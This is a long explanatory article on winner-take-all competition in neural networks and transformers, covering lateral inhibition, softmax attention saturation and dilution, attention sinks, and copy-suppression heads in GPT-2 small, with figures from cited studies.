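# Winner-take-all competition inside trained transformers and its consequences for safety

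## What winner-take-all competition is and how to recognise it

Winner-take-all is a kind of competition in which the strongest of several rival signals stays active and drives the others to near zero. The term comes from neuroscience and the study of artificial neural networks, where a small circuit of mutually inhibiting cells can pick out the largest of its inputs. Researchers see something similar inside large language models, where one part of the network makes a word more likely, another part makes it less likely, and the model produces a single answer. Whether these signals suppress one another or merely add up matters for safety. If they add up, the weaker ones can still be measured. If they suppress one another, a tester who sees one behaviour learns little about the behaviours it has suppressed, and an engineer who removes the visible behaviour may uncover another.

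### How a transformer predicts the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so an earlier signal stays in the stream unless a later layer adds the opposite signal.

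Each layer has two parts. The first consists of attention heads, which move information between positions. A head scores the earlier positions for relevance to the current one, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and copies in a weighted mixture of their contents. The second part, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons measures how well the residual stream matches some pattern and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to the match. Most models also rescale the stream to a standard size before each part processes it.

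After the last layer the model compares the final vector with every token in its vocabulary. The comparison gives each token a logit, a raw score, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose a model is given the text "The capital of France is", and the only candidates for the next token are "Paris" with a logit of 5, "Lyon" with 4 and "the" with 1. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. Because the probabilities must sum to one, raising one token's logit lowers the probability of every other token, even if the other logits stay the same. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. Softmax also sets the weights inside attention heads, where it acts as a soft winner-take-all.

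A concept may not correspond to a single neuron, so researchers look for features, which are directions in the model's activations that represent a recognisable concept or function. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to reconstruct the model's activations by combining only a few directions at a time from a large dictionary.

Researchers in this field often use three interventions. Ablation means removing or overwriting a component's activity to see what changes. Activation patching means running the model on two prompts, copying a component's activity from the first run into the second, and checking how much the second run's answer shifts towards the first's. Steering means changing the model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to the residual stream, or removing it from the stream, while the model runs.

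### From the crab's eye to a computing element

Inhibition means that activity in one unit or feature lowers the activity of another. Inhibition is lateral when the two are at the same stage of processing and represent alternatives. The physiologist H. Keffer Hartline measured it in the horseshoe crab, whose eye has many separate receptors, each with its own nerve fibre. In *Visual receptors and retinal interaction* (1967), Hartline recalled that he first assumed the receptors were independent, then noticed that stray lights in the laboratory often slowed a receptor's firing. When he lit two neighbouring receptors separately, they fired 53 and 46 impulses in a second and a half. When he lit them together, they fired 43 and 35. Cutting the nerve bundles that run sideways between receptors eliminated the effect.

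How much a receptor is suppressed depends on how fast its neighbour is firing, not on how much light falls on the neighbour. When a receptor slows its neighbour, it therefore also reduces the neighbour's suppression of it, so the two rates must settle together. Hartline described this with a pair of equations, in which each receptor's response is what it would have been alone, minus a coefficient times the amount by which the neighbour's response exceeds a threshold.

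Both receptors kept firing. The stronger one's lead grew from 7 impulses to 8, and the ratio between them rose from 1.15 to 1.23. This is contrast enhancement, which makes edges stand out, and it is far weaker than winner-take-all competition. Winner-take-all circuits use lateral inhibition, but lateral inhibition often occurs without producing a winner-take-all circuit.

*On the Computational Power of Winner-Take-All* (Maass, 2000) gives the standard formal treatment of winner-take-all. A hard winner-take-all gate receives n numbers and outputs 1 at the position of the largest and 0 everywhere else. A k-winner-take-all gate outputs 1 for each of the k largest. A soft gate gives each input a graded output that reflects its rank. For networks with graded signals, a looser sense of "soft" is more useful, in which competition increases the largest signal's advantage but leaves the others partly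 active.

Maass then compared the computing power of such a gate with that of the threshold gate, which outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a set level. A single k-winner gate, fed only with positively weighted sums, can compute what any two-layer circuit of threshold gates computes, except on a negligible set of borderline inputs. A single soft gate fed in the same way can approximate any continuous function to any desired accuracy. So a network could use inhibition only for competition without losing computing power, which interested neuroscientists because at most about 15 per cent of the cortex's neurons are inhibitory. Winner-take-all stages are common in models of visual attention and decision-making, and in global workspace theory mental contents compete to be broadcast to the rest of the brain. Maass's theorems make it plausible that training could produce networks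 that use competition, but they are not evidence that any particular network does.

### Two competing units

The smallest example has two units with inputs I1 and I2, each of which subtracts w times the other's activity:

x1 = max(0, I1 − w·x2)

x2 = max(0, I2 − w·x1)

The number w sets the strength of inhibition, and the max stops activity from going below zero. The outcome of the competition depends on whether w is smaller or larger than 1.

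| Strength w | Inputs | Settled activities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 and 0.9 | 1.0 and 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 and 0.9 | 0.73 and 0.53 |
| 0.95 | 1.0 and 0.9 | 1.0 and 0 |
| 0.95 | 1.0 and 0.99 | 0.61 and 0.41 |
| 2 | 1.0 and 0.9 | 1.0 and 0, or 0 and 0.9 |

At w = 0.5 both units stay active. Their average drops from 0.95 to 0.63, while the gap between them doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. *Problem Set 3* (2005), from the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung's MIT course, covers the general case, a network in which every unit excites itself and the summed activity inhibits all units. If the excitation and inhibition have the same strength w, each unit's effect on itself cancels, leaving exactly the pair above. While both units are active, inhibition multiplies the gap by 1/(1 − w) and the average by 1/(1 + w). In his lecture slides for the course, *Lateral inhibition* (2005), Seung writes that "Lateral inhibition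 amplifies differences relative to commonalities."

Above w = 1, the balance point with both units active becomes unstable. At w = 2 it lies at 0.27 and 0.37, and any nudge away from it grows until one unit is silent. Starting from rest, the unit with the larger input wins. But if unit 2, which has the smaller input, starts with a lead of a little over 0.1, it silences unit 1 and stays on at 0.9. In Seung's analysis, any unit can remain the winner if its input exceeds a certain fraction of the largest one, which is a half for this pair at w = 2. Hahnloser (1998) found that larger networks of this type reliably select the largest input only when self-excitation is marginal. When the inputs are exactly tied, tiny fluctuations or the starting state determine which unit wins, according to the chapter *Dynamics of decision making* in the textbook Neuronal Dynamics.

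The two rows for w = 0.95 show that soft competition can look like winner-take-all if only one pair of inputs is tested. With inputs of 1.0 and 0.9, the weaker unit is silent because the competition has pushed its activity down to the lower limit of zero. When the inputs are closer together, both units are active.

### Loops in the brain, layers in the transformer

The units reach all these settled values only if they keep adjusting to each other until nothing changes. Brain circuits can do that because their connections form loops. But a transformer makes only one pass per token, from the first layer to the last. Two heads in the same layer both read the residual stream before either has written to it, so neither can inhibit the other, and a later head cannot inhibit an earlier one. Two features carried in the stream could, however, compete over several layers, with each layer making one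 round of adjustments.

The number of layers limits how far the competition can get. Suppose the activities start at zero and each layer applies the two equations once in full. At w = 0.5, five layers bring both units to within about 0.025 of their final values. At w = 2, the units never settle. They jump to 1.0 and 0.9, inhibit each other to zero, and jump up again. Smaller steps let them settle but require more layers. If each layer moves the activities only a fifth of the way towards their targets, the loser drops below 0.05 at the thirteenth layer.

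A feedforward network can also pick a winner without the loop. Maass described a circuit that compares every pair of inputs and then counts how many comparisons each input wins, which takes two layers however many inputs there are. The circuit needs n(n − 1)/2 + n threshold gates, and Maass proved that no feedforward circuit of such gates can use fewer. That is 55 gates for ten candidates, 5,050 for a hundred, and about 1.25 billion for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Transformer neurons give graded outputs, so the bound does not apply exactly, but it suggests that neurons alone are more likely to implement winner-take-all competition among a few candidates than among thousands.

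Spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses, show a similar trade-off between time and hardware. In *Winner-Take-All Computation in Spiking Neural Networks*, Lynch, Musco and Parter (2019) studied how to pick one winner among n equally active inputs. Two inhibitory neurons are enough if the network has on the order of log n steps. With on the order of log n inhibitory neurons, the expected time no longer grows with n. A single auxiliary neuron is not enough, because it cannot both produce a result quickly and keep it stable. In an earlier paper, *Computational Tradeoffs in Biological Neural Networks* (2016), the same researchers distinguished a looped network's settling time from its number of layers. In a transformer the two coincide, at least within one token. The only loop is through the generated text, which the model reads back as it writes, so an early word can commit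 it to one continuation.

### Four tests

Winner-take-all competition is easy to mistake for two more ordinary things, opposing contributions and negative correlation. A component makes an opposing contribution when its output lowers a candidate's score, whether or not it lowers any other component's activity. Two signals are negatively correlated when they are seldom high together. Four tests distinguish winner-take-all competition from both.

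1. Raising one signal lowers its rival.
2. A small lead grows.
3. Near a tie, the outcome is all-or-none.
4. The loser stops influencing later processing.

Test 1 requires a drop in the rival's own activity, not just a change in the answer. Suppose one head adds 3 to the logit of "Mary" and another subtracts 2. Doubling the second head's output takes the logit from 1 to −1, which may well change the answer, but the first head still adds 3, so it has not been inhibited. A negative correlation between features is not enough either. Features for French and German are rarely active together because few passages are in both languages, yet adding the French direction to a German passage may leave the German feature unchanged. Training a sparse autoencoder also discourages many features from being active at once, which can make two features look mutually exclusive when nothing in the model separates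 them. Even a drop in the rival's activity can be a false positive. The model rescales the residual stream, so adding any large vector shrinks everything else that later components read. The control is to add an unrelated vector of the same size and check whether the rival's activity falls just as far.

Test 2 compares the lead before and after the suspected competition, both as a difference and as a ratio. Both measures are needed because doubling all signals increases only the difference, while subtracting the same amount from both signals increases only the ratio. In the two-unit example at w = 0.5, both measures grow, with the ratio rising from 1.11 to 1.38. An opposing contribution aimed at the front-runner shrinks the lead. If it takes 0.5 off a logit of 5 when the runner-up has 4, it halves the lead. Two features that always split a fixed total have a perfect negative correlation,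 but if their values are 0.55 and 0.45 in one layer and the same in the next, the lead has not grown. A fixed threshold followed by amplification can increase both measures without any competition, so test 2 should be used together with test 1. Seung's network also applies a threshold and then amplifies, but its threshold rises and falls with the activity of the rivals.

Test 3 uses a series of inputs that moves in small steps from favouring one signal to favouring the other. Under winner-take-all, the activities jump at some point in the series. The features that split a fixed total change gradually, passing through 0.51 and 0.49 to reach 0.50 each. The printed answer can't distinguish the two cases, because it can flip when the components behind it barely move. If the two top logits are 2.01 and 2.00, a model that always prints the top token prints the first, and a change of 0.02 flips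 the output. In a looped circuit, a further sign is hysteresis, where the switch comes at different points in the two directions. With w = 2 and I1 fixed at 1, a rising I2 takes over only when it reaches 2, and a falling I2 loses only when it reaches 0.5. A transformer begins each token's pass afresh, so hysteresis could arise there only from what its heads fetch from earlier positions.

Test 4 requires that a loser stop affecting the result. In Seung's problem set, students show that silent units do not inhibit the active ones, as if the silent units had been removed from the network. The equivalent experiment in a transformer is to ablate the loser after the competition and check for downstream changes. In the earlier example, "Mary" has a net logit of 1. If the only other candidate has a logit of 0, "Mary" wins with a probability of 0.73. Removing the subtracting head raises that probability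 to 0.95, so the head was affecting the result even though it failed to stop "Mary". The weaker of two negatively correlated features can likewise remain active at 0.45 and affect every later component that reads it. This is the hardest of the tests for a transformer to pass because the residual stream is additive, so a losing signal continues to have an effect until some layer cancels it or all later layers ignore it.

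The two-unit example passes all four tests at w = 2. At w = 0.5 it passes only tests 1 and 2, which is the pattern for soft winner-take-all competition.

### Competition that designers build in

Some models have competition built in by design, so nobody needs to test for it. In *Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) replaced the softmax in attention with a hard winner-take-all step, so that each position attends only to the highest-scoring token. This was meant to save energy on specialised chips. A hard choice has no usable gradient (the direction in which training should adjust each weight), so they used the gradient of softmax instead. Some sparse autoencoders also use a k-winner rule, which keeps only the k most active features.

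In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025) built a k-winner rule into training, hoping to make a model easier to interpret. They trained small eight-layer transformers on simple children's stories and added gating weights that scored the attention units and neurons for every input. Only the k highest-scoring units stayed on, with k set to 1, 2, 4 or 8. The model computed each prediction twice, once with only those units on and once with everything on, and training reduced the error of both. The researchers removed the gates after training, so the finished model is an ordinary transformer with no winner-take-all step, and any remaining selectivity is in its ordinary weights.

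A sparse autoencoder needed an average of 7.22 active features to describe the baseline model's activations, but only 4.01 to 5.48 for the constrained models. An automated search for the connections behind one grammatical task kept 79 in the baseline and as few as 30 under the constraint. The constraint also raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 13 to 22 per cent. Harsher competition did not always reduce the number of features needed, which was higher for the models with one winner than for those with four.

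The constrained models were less sparse overall. Ferrao and colleagues measured sparsity with the L1 norm, a sum of absolute values in which a lower figure counts as sparser, and found 0.44 for the baseline against 0.62 to 0.76 for the constrained models. They concluded that the constraint had made units more specialised without making the network less active overall. The L1 figures are weak support for that, because the norm also rises when the same number of active values get larger, and the paper describes it in one place as a norm of activations and in another as a sum of weights. The drop in active features is a firmer result, though it comes from models of about three million parameters trained only on stories for toddlers.

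## How softmax makes tokens compete for attention

The two-unit circuit needed repeated adjustments before one unit won, but an attention head gets a similar result in one step. Softmax divides each token's exponentiated score by the sum of these values for all tokens, so each attention weight depends on every token's score.

### One head, step by step

An attention head computes a separate result for each position in the text. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, set out the steps. The head multiplies the residual stream at the current position by a learned matrix, which produces a query vector. It multiplies the stream at every position it can read by two more matrices, which produce a key and a value for each position. The dot product of the query with a position's key is that position's score, which is high when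 the two vectors are long and point the same way. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values:

s_i = q · k_i / √d

p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

output = Σ_i p_i v_i

Here d is the number of entries in a key. Most models divide by the square root of d so that scores do not grow just because the vectors have more entries. Models that generate text also give every position after the current one a score of minus infinity, so its weight is exactly zero.

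Suppose three tokens have scores of 3, 2 and 1. Softmax gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If their values are the single numbers 1, 5 and 10, the head outputs 2.79, a blend of all three. Multiplying the scores by five leaves their order unchanged but turns the weights into 0.993, 0.007 and almost 0. The output is then 1.03, close to the first token's value of 1.

The derivative of softmax describes how each weight responds to a small change in each score:

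∂p_i/∂s_j = p_i(δ_ij − p_j)

The symbol δ_ij is 1 when i and j are the same token and 0 otherwise. A token's own score therefore raises its weight at the rate p_i(1 − p_i), and every other token's score lowers it at the rate p_i p_j. With weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, a small rise in the first score increases the first weight at a rate of 0.22 and decreases the other two at rates of 0.16 and 0.06. The gain equals the losses because the tokens compete for a total weight that is always 1. Each of the other tokens loses in proportion to its own weight, so the second keeps 2.7 times the weight of the third however high the first score rises. The inhibition in the two-unit circuit worked by subtraction, which would have changed that ratio.

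Attention weights pass the first of the four tests because raising one token's score lowers the other tokens' weights, although it leaves their scores unchanged. They fail the third because they don't jump near a tie. With two tokens whose scores differ by 0.1, the weights are 0.525 and 0.475. Multiplying the scores by five widens this to 0.62 and 0.38, but both weights still pass smoothly through one half when the token with the higher score changes. Softmax attention is therefore a soft winner-take-all, and it gets closer to a hard one as the scores are scaled up.

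The hard version that Zhou and colleagues built for spiking transformers gives losing tokens zero weight. They also describe an intermediate rule, sparsemax, which subtracts a shared threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero. The threshold depends on the scores, much as it does in Seung's network. Sparsemax turns scores of 3, 2 and 1 into weights of 1, 0 and 0, but it turns scores of 3, 2.5 and 1 into weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

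### Why training can push heads towards saturation

A head is saturated when softmax gives nearly all the weight to one token, so that small changes in the scores have almost no effect. In the example with scores multiplied by five, the derivative of the first weight with respect to its own score falls from 0.22 to 0.007. Methods that use gradients to measure a token's importance can therefore miss the token that matters most.

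Training can produce this state without anyone intending it. In *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023) analysed a one-layer attention model that sorts inputs into two classes. They held the output weights fixed, so that each token had a set usefulness for the correct answer, and trained only the vector that determines the attention scores. Moving weight onto a more useful token reduces the error. Because softmax never quite reaches 1, lengthening the vector always reduces the error further, so the vector grows without limit. Its direction converges to the max-margin direction, which, for a given length, maximises the gap between the chosen token's score and the next-highest score. In the limit, the chosen token receives all the weight.

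Training does not always select the most useful token. Tarzanagh and colleagues proved that it does so from any starting point only when there is a single training example and all other tokens are equally useful. In general, training can settle on a token that is better only than its closest rivals, and the starting point affects which one. *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) extends the result to a model that also learns its token vectors, but it assumes that every training sequence contains exactly one relevant token and that the direction settles. Ordinary text satisfies neither set of conditions, so these theorems explain a tendency but do not predict what a given head will do.

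In *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) examined 104 saved versions of T5, a Google language model with 220 million parameters, from across its training. The norm of the parameters, a measure of their overall size, grew with the square root of the number of training steps, while their direction changed less and less. The researchers proved that if all parameters keep growing at the same rate, the network approaches a saturated one, in which the scores are so large that every softmax puts all its weight on the highest score, except at ties.

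To see how close real models were to saturation, researchers multiplied all the parameters by 1,000 and compared each layer's activations before and after. In the final layers of T5 and XLNet, the cosine similarity was at least 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. In small models of 38 million parameters, it reached 1.00. Once saturated, most heads in the small models trained on newspaper text either attended to about one position or spread their weight evenly over the whole sequence, about 41 positions on average. Saturated heads can still spread their weight evenly because large parameters sharpen only existing differences between scores. If all the scores are tied, multiplying them by 1,000 leaves the weights equal.

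Unusual inputs can also saturate a head. *SSA* (2025) covers models that learn a numerical task from examples in the prompt. An input that represents a large number can have a large vector, which can raise its score enough that it gets nearly all the weight, even if it is irrelevant to the task. A head that usually blends several tokens may therefore put nearly all its weight on one when the input is unfamiliar.

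### Why long contexts undo it

Saturation depends on both the leader's advantage and the number of rivals. If one token scores 5 points above n equal rivals, its weight is exp(5)/(exp(5) + n). Each rival gets very little weight, but if there are enough of them, together they can get most of it.

| Number of rivals | Weight of a token 5 points ahead | Lead needed to keep 94% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 5.0 |
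| 100 | 60% | 7.3 |
| 1,000 | 13% | 9.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.015% | 16.5 |

Veličković and colleagues proved that this dilution is unavoidable in standard transformers. A model with a fixed vocabulary has a limited set of possible inputs, and its continuous layers can only turn these into vectors of limited size. The gap between the highest and lowest scores therefore cannot exceed a constant δ, however long the text is. In a text of n tokens, no token's weight can exceed exp(δ)/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

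The ceiling matters in practice because real spreads are modest. When the researchers gave Google's Gemma 2B model a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the spread in its heads ranged from 2.28 to 14.78, with an average of 5.69. Over 4,000 positions, a head with the average spread could give no token more than about 7 per cent of its weight, even if every other token had the lowest score. A head with the widest spread could give one token over 99 per cent. Because the model rescales the stream before it reaches a head, a wide spread requires large query and key matrices, which the growth of parameters during training can produce.

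They also trained a single head to find the largest item in a set of up to 16. It was right 98.6 per cent of the time with 16 items, 53.8 per cent with 1,024 and 12.4 per cent with 16,384. Replacing softmax after training with a rule that always picks the highest-scoring item does not solve the problem, because on large sets the wrong item sometimes has the highest score. Sharpening the weights only when they were too spread out raised accuracy at 1,024 items to 57.7 per cent.

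Dilution also appears in a realistic search task. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 0.6 billion parameters to read a collection of documents and generate the code of the one that answers a query. On one dataset it chose correctly 95.8 per cent of the time among 500 documents, but only 0.2 per cent among 10,000, or roughly a million tokens. At layer 19, where the model was settling on the first digit of the code, the share of the attention output that came from the right document fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The combined weight of many wrong documents, rather than any single one, had displaced it. The output as a whole shrank by only about a third, so later layers received a vector of nearly normal size that was almost entirely an average of wrong documents.

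As the table's last column shows, a token's lead must grow with the logarithm of the number of rivals for it to keep the same share of attention. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) proposes doing this by multiplying the scores by s log n, where n is the number of tokens and s is a learned number. Models trained this way from the start handled long contexts better, and models that switched during or after training gained some of the benefit. *TabICLv2* (2026), which presents a model for tabular data, cites a theoretical analysis by Chen and colleagues showing that logarithmic scaling is necessary to keep attention sharp as the context grows. It also describes an alternative in which a small network sets the sharpness separately for each query.

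Gollapudi and colleagues tried this scaling on their search model, and accuracy among 10,000 documents rose from 0.2 to about 17 per cent. They also tried scoring the documents at layer 16 and letting only the top 256 through to later attention, which is a k-winner rule applied to documents. That gave 18.8 per cent, close to the 20.2 per cent of a conventional search model built on the same base. Sharper competition is only a partial fix because it counters dilution but cannot help a token that no longer has the highest score. Among 10,000 documents, at least one head in layer 19 ranked the right document first for only 8 per cent of queries, down from 98 per cent among 500.

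### Attention sinks

The fixed total causes a different problem when none of the available tokens is useful to a head, because the weights must still sum to 1. In most trained transformers, much of the weight then goes to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a model with 15 billion parameters, the first token received 46.7 per cent of the attention averaged over all layers, and 83 per cent in one layer.

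Such a token, called an attention sink, can take most of the weight while adding little to the output, because its value vector is close to zero. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, traces this observation to earlier work on BERT, a text model in which punctuation-like separator tokens received high weights but had near-zero values. The sink's weight therefore controls the size of the head's output, and a sink that takes nearly all the weight effectively switches the head off. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows that the head's output is the mixture it would have produced without the sink, multiplied by 1 minus the sink's weight. If the sink has 80 per cent of the weight, the output is a fifth of what it would otherwise be, and the proportions among the remaining tokens do not change.

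If sinks let heads switch off, a separate off switch should make sinks unnecessary. Qiu and colleagues tested this by adding a gate, a set of learned multipliers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current position and scale the head's output. They trained several versions from scratch and measured each one's perplexity (lower is better) and the share of attention that went to the first token.

| Version of the model | Attention on first token | Perplexity |
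|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | 6.03 |
| Separate gate for each entry of each head's output | 4.8% | 5.76 |
| One gate per head | 7.3% | 5.79 |
| Gate shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.80 |
| Gate on the values, before they are mixed | 29.7% | 5.82 |
| Gate that ignores the input | 36.4% | 5.92 |
| Gate that cannot go below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.90 |

The pattern supports the off-switch explanation. The sink nearly vanishes only when the gate can close for a particular head at a particular position, and it hardly shrinks when the gate cannot close. It is less clear that sinks do harm. At 32,000 tokens, within the length used in training, the gated model scored 79.8 on a long-context benchmark and the ungated one 79.5. When the researchers extended both models to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7.

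Other designs let the weights sum to less than 1. One of these, softmax-1, adds 1 to the denominator:

p_i = exp(s_i) / (1 + Σ_j exp(s_j))

With ten tokens that all score −5, ordinary softmax gives each of them 10 per cent. Softmax-1 gives all ten together about 6 per cent, so the head adds very little to the output. According to the survey, switching to softmax-1 reduced first-token attention from 65 to 3.3 per cent. *Softpick* (2025) presents a function that can set every weight to exactly zero. In models of 340 million parameters, one head of the softmax version put most of its weight on the first token for every sample text. In the Softpick version, the same head put no weight on any token for one text and attended to a few specific tokens in two others.

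Adding a dedicated sink has worked less well. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested an extra learned score in each head that competes with the real tokens. It absorbed much of the unused weight in some heads, but in others the first token remained the sink, and the final design omits the extra score. Gollapudi and colleagues found that a similar addition barely helped their search model, raising accuracy among 10,000 documents from 0.2 to 2.5 per cent. A fixed extra score can absorb weight when nothing matches, but it can't restore the weight a useful token loses to thousands of competing tokens.

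Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) note in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* that Kimi K3, a large Chinese model with a million-token context, uses gated attention in 24 of its 93 layers and a different mechanism without softmax in the other 69. Its developers have published benchmark scores at that length but no measurements of sinks. In experiments on models of about a million parameters, Rizwan and colleagues found that a gate did not reproduce the reduction in sinks that Qiu and colleagues reported, whereas changing only the training objective removed almost all of the sink. Results from such small models are weak evidence about large ones, but they suggest that the fixed total is only part of the cause. The fixed total makes a sink useful, and the training objective affects whether one forms.

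### Putting features into the competition

The scores in a head come from vectors that combine many features. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) studies which features win attention, using only the weights of the model and its sparse autoencoder, without running any text. Liu and Deng passed each feature's direction through the query and key matrices of every head in the next layer to get a query and a key for that feature. They then computed the score between every pair of features and applied softmax across all the keys for each query.

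Keys compete for a query's attention because the query's weights must sum to 1, so a larger weight for one key leaves less for the others. Queries do not compete for a key, because each query has its own softmax. A key can receive a weight of 0.9 from one query and 0.9 from a hundred others. Liu and Deng therefore used separate criteria for queries and keys. A feature was a "query specialist" if, in at least one head, it gave more than 95 per cent of its attention to just ten keys. It was a "key hub" if the ten queries that attended to it most gave it, on average, more than 25 per cent of their attention. The share of features that met each criterion, averaged over layers, differed widely between models.

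| Model | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 39.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8% | 0.9% |

The test is stricter than a real forward pass because every feature in the dictionary competes at once (16,384 for Gemma-2-9B and 32,768 for Llama), whereas only a few hundred might be active on real text. By the dilution formula, a single feature needs a lead of about 8.7 points to hold 95 per cent of the weight against 300 equally scored others, but 12.7 against the full Gemma dictionary and 13.3 against Llama's. Llama's lower figures may partly reflect its larger dictionary, which raises the required lead and can also split one concept among several features, weakening each one's score.

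The simulation also differs from a real forward pass, where positions compete and each one carries many features. Two features active at the same position contribute to the same key, so they raise or lower one shared score and do not compete with each other. Each feature's contribution also scales with how strongly it is active, which the simulation leaves out. A feature that dominates the simulated competition could attract attention, but whether its position wins depends on the rest of the text.

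Liu and Deng tested that potential by ablating features while the model processed real text. For comparison, they also ablated a matched feature for each one, which was active at the same position and similar in size but had failed both criteria. Removing a query specialist changed the relevant head's attention pattern more than removing its match in 93 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer, and the median effect was at least 43 times as large. Removing a key hub changed the attention its position received from later positions at least 9 times as much as removing its match, though the absolute change was typically only about a tenth of a percentage point, averaged over many later positions. These experiments show that the features help direct attention, but they are not evidence that one feature inhibits another, because they did not measure whether any rival feature became more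 active.

### What a head's winner decides

Softmax makes positions compete only within one head, for one query. Each head's weights for a query sum to 1 separately, so if one head gives "Mary" a weight of 0.99 and another in the same layer gives "John" 0.99, the layer adds both heads' outputs in full.

A token that loses in one head also keeps its own residual stream, so another head can still read it at full strength. A weight of 0.007 removes the token almost entirely from the first head's output, which is enough to pass the fourth test in that head.

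A head's attention weights determine which position it reads, while its value and output matrices determine what it writes as a result. A saturated head that gives nearly all its weight to "Mary" may therefore raise the logit of "Mary", leave it unchanged or, as some heads do, lower it.

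## Attention heads that lower the leading candidate

Some attention heads lower the logit of the token they attend to, most strongly when the model is already about to predict that token. The best-studied example is L10H7 in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Researchers number layers and heads from zero, so L10H7 is head 7 in layer 10, the second-to-last layer. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues set out to explain what this head does on ordinary web text, not just on one artificial task.

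### Copy suppression in three steps

Suppose the text so far is "All's fair in love and". Words that have appeared once tend to appear again, and the earlier layers of GPT-2 small predict a second "love". Copy suppression then lowers that prediction.

1. Components in earlier layers raise the score of a token that is already in the text, here "love".
2. L10H7 attends from "and" back to "love", because its query depends on which token the residual stream currently predicts.
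3. The head adds a vector to the stream that lowers the logit of "love".

When the head lowers "love", the correct word "war" gets a larger share of the probability. The same happens after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", where the head lowers "Adobe" and the correct word is "passwords".

To see how typical such cases are, McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5 per cent of predictions that L10H7 affected most, which account for half of the head's total contribution to reducing prediction error. They read the model's intermediate predictions with the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to the residual stream at an intermediate layer. In 80 per cent of the sampled cases, a token from earlier in the text was among the model's top ten predictions before the head acted, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten whose logits it lowered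 most.

### Evidence from the weights

A head's weights show how it would treat any token, including those missing from a sample of text. McDougall and colleagues passed each token in the vocabulary through the head's value and output matrices and ranked the effects on all the logits. For 84.7 per cent of the roughly 50,000 tokens, the token itself was among the ten that the head lowered most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". The head also lowers tokens closely related to the one it attends to, so attending to "prisons" can lower "prison" more than "prisons".

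The researchers tested what the head attends to by giving it a query made from the direction that raises a single token's logit. For 95.7 per cent of the vocabulary, the highest-scoring key belonged to the same token. GPT-2 small uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score output tokens, so a head that matched identical tokens might also produce this result. But the match was much weaker when the researchers built the query from the token's input representation. The head therefore responds to the token the model is predicting and not just to the one it has read.

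To find out how much of the head's behaviour this account explains, they removed everything else the head does. At each position they kept its output only from the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and from each of these they kept only the part that lowered the token's own logit. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

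share explained = 1 − D(copy suppression only) / D(head removed)

The share is 100 per cent if the stripped-down head leaves the predictions unchanged, and 0 per cent if it does no better than removing the head's direct effect. It averaged 76.9 per cent overall and 88.1 per cent on the predictions where removing the head mattered most.

That figure depends on the measure. The share was 45 per cent when McDougall and colleagues used the size of the change in prediction error on each token. What the head writes is also better established than what makes it attend. When they recomputed its attention using only the predicted tokens' directions, they recovered 25 per cent of the effect, and 61 per cent after allowing for related words and fitting a correction for each token. Something else in the residual stream helps to direct the head, but they did not identify it.

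### The indirect-object task

Researchers had encountered L10H7 before anyone described copy suppression. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary", which appears only once. Across 100,000 such prompts, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3 per cent of the time. The average lead was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the repeated one.

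Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 heads. Three name movers at the end of the chain, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, attend from the last position to "Mary" and raise its logit. Two other heads, L10H7 and L11H10, which they called negative name movers, also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. To measure each head's direct effect, they replaced its contribution to the final logits with its contribution on a prompt containing three unrelated names. This reduced the lead of "Mary" when the head was a name mover and increased it when the head was a negative name mover.

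Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative heads, which look like a defect when judged on this task alone, help the model hedge. Copy suppression is a more specific explanation. The name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the text, so the negative heads attend to it and lower its logit. McDougall and colleagues found that the negative heads' attention to the name depends on the name movers' output. L10H7 also lowers the token that would continue a repeated sequence of random tokens, so its behaviour is not specific to names. The same heads are also involved when a fact in the prompt contradicts one the model has memorised.

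### A smaller lead and better calibration

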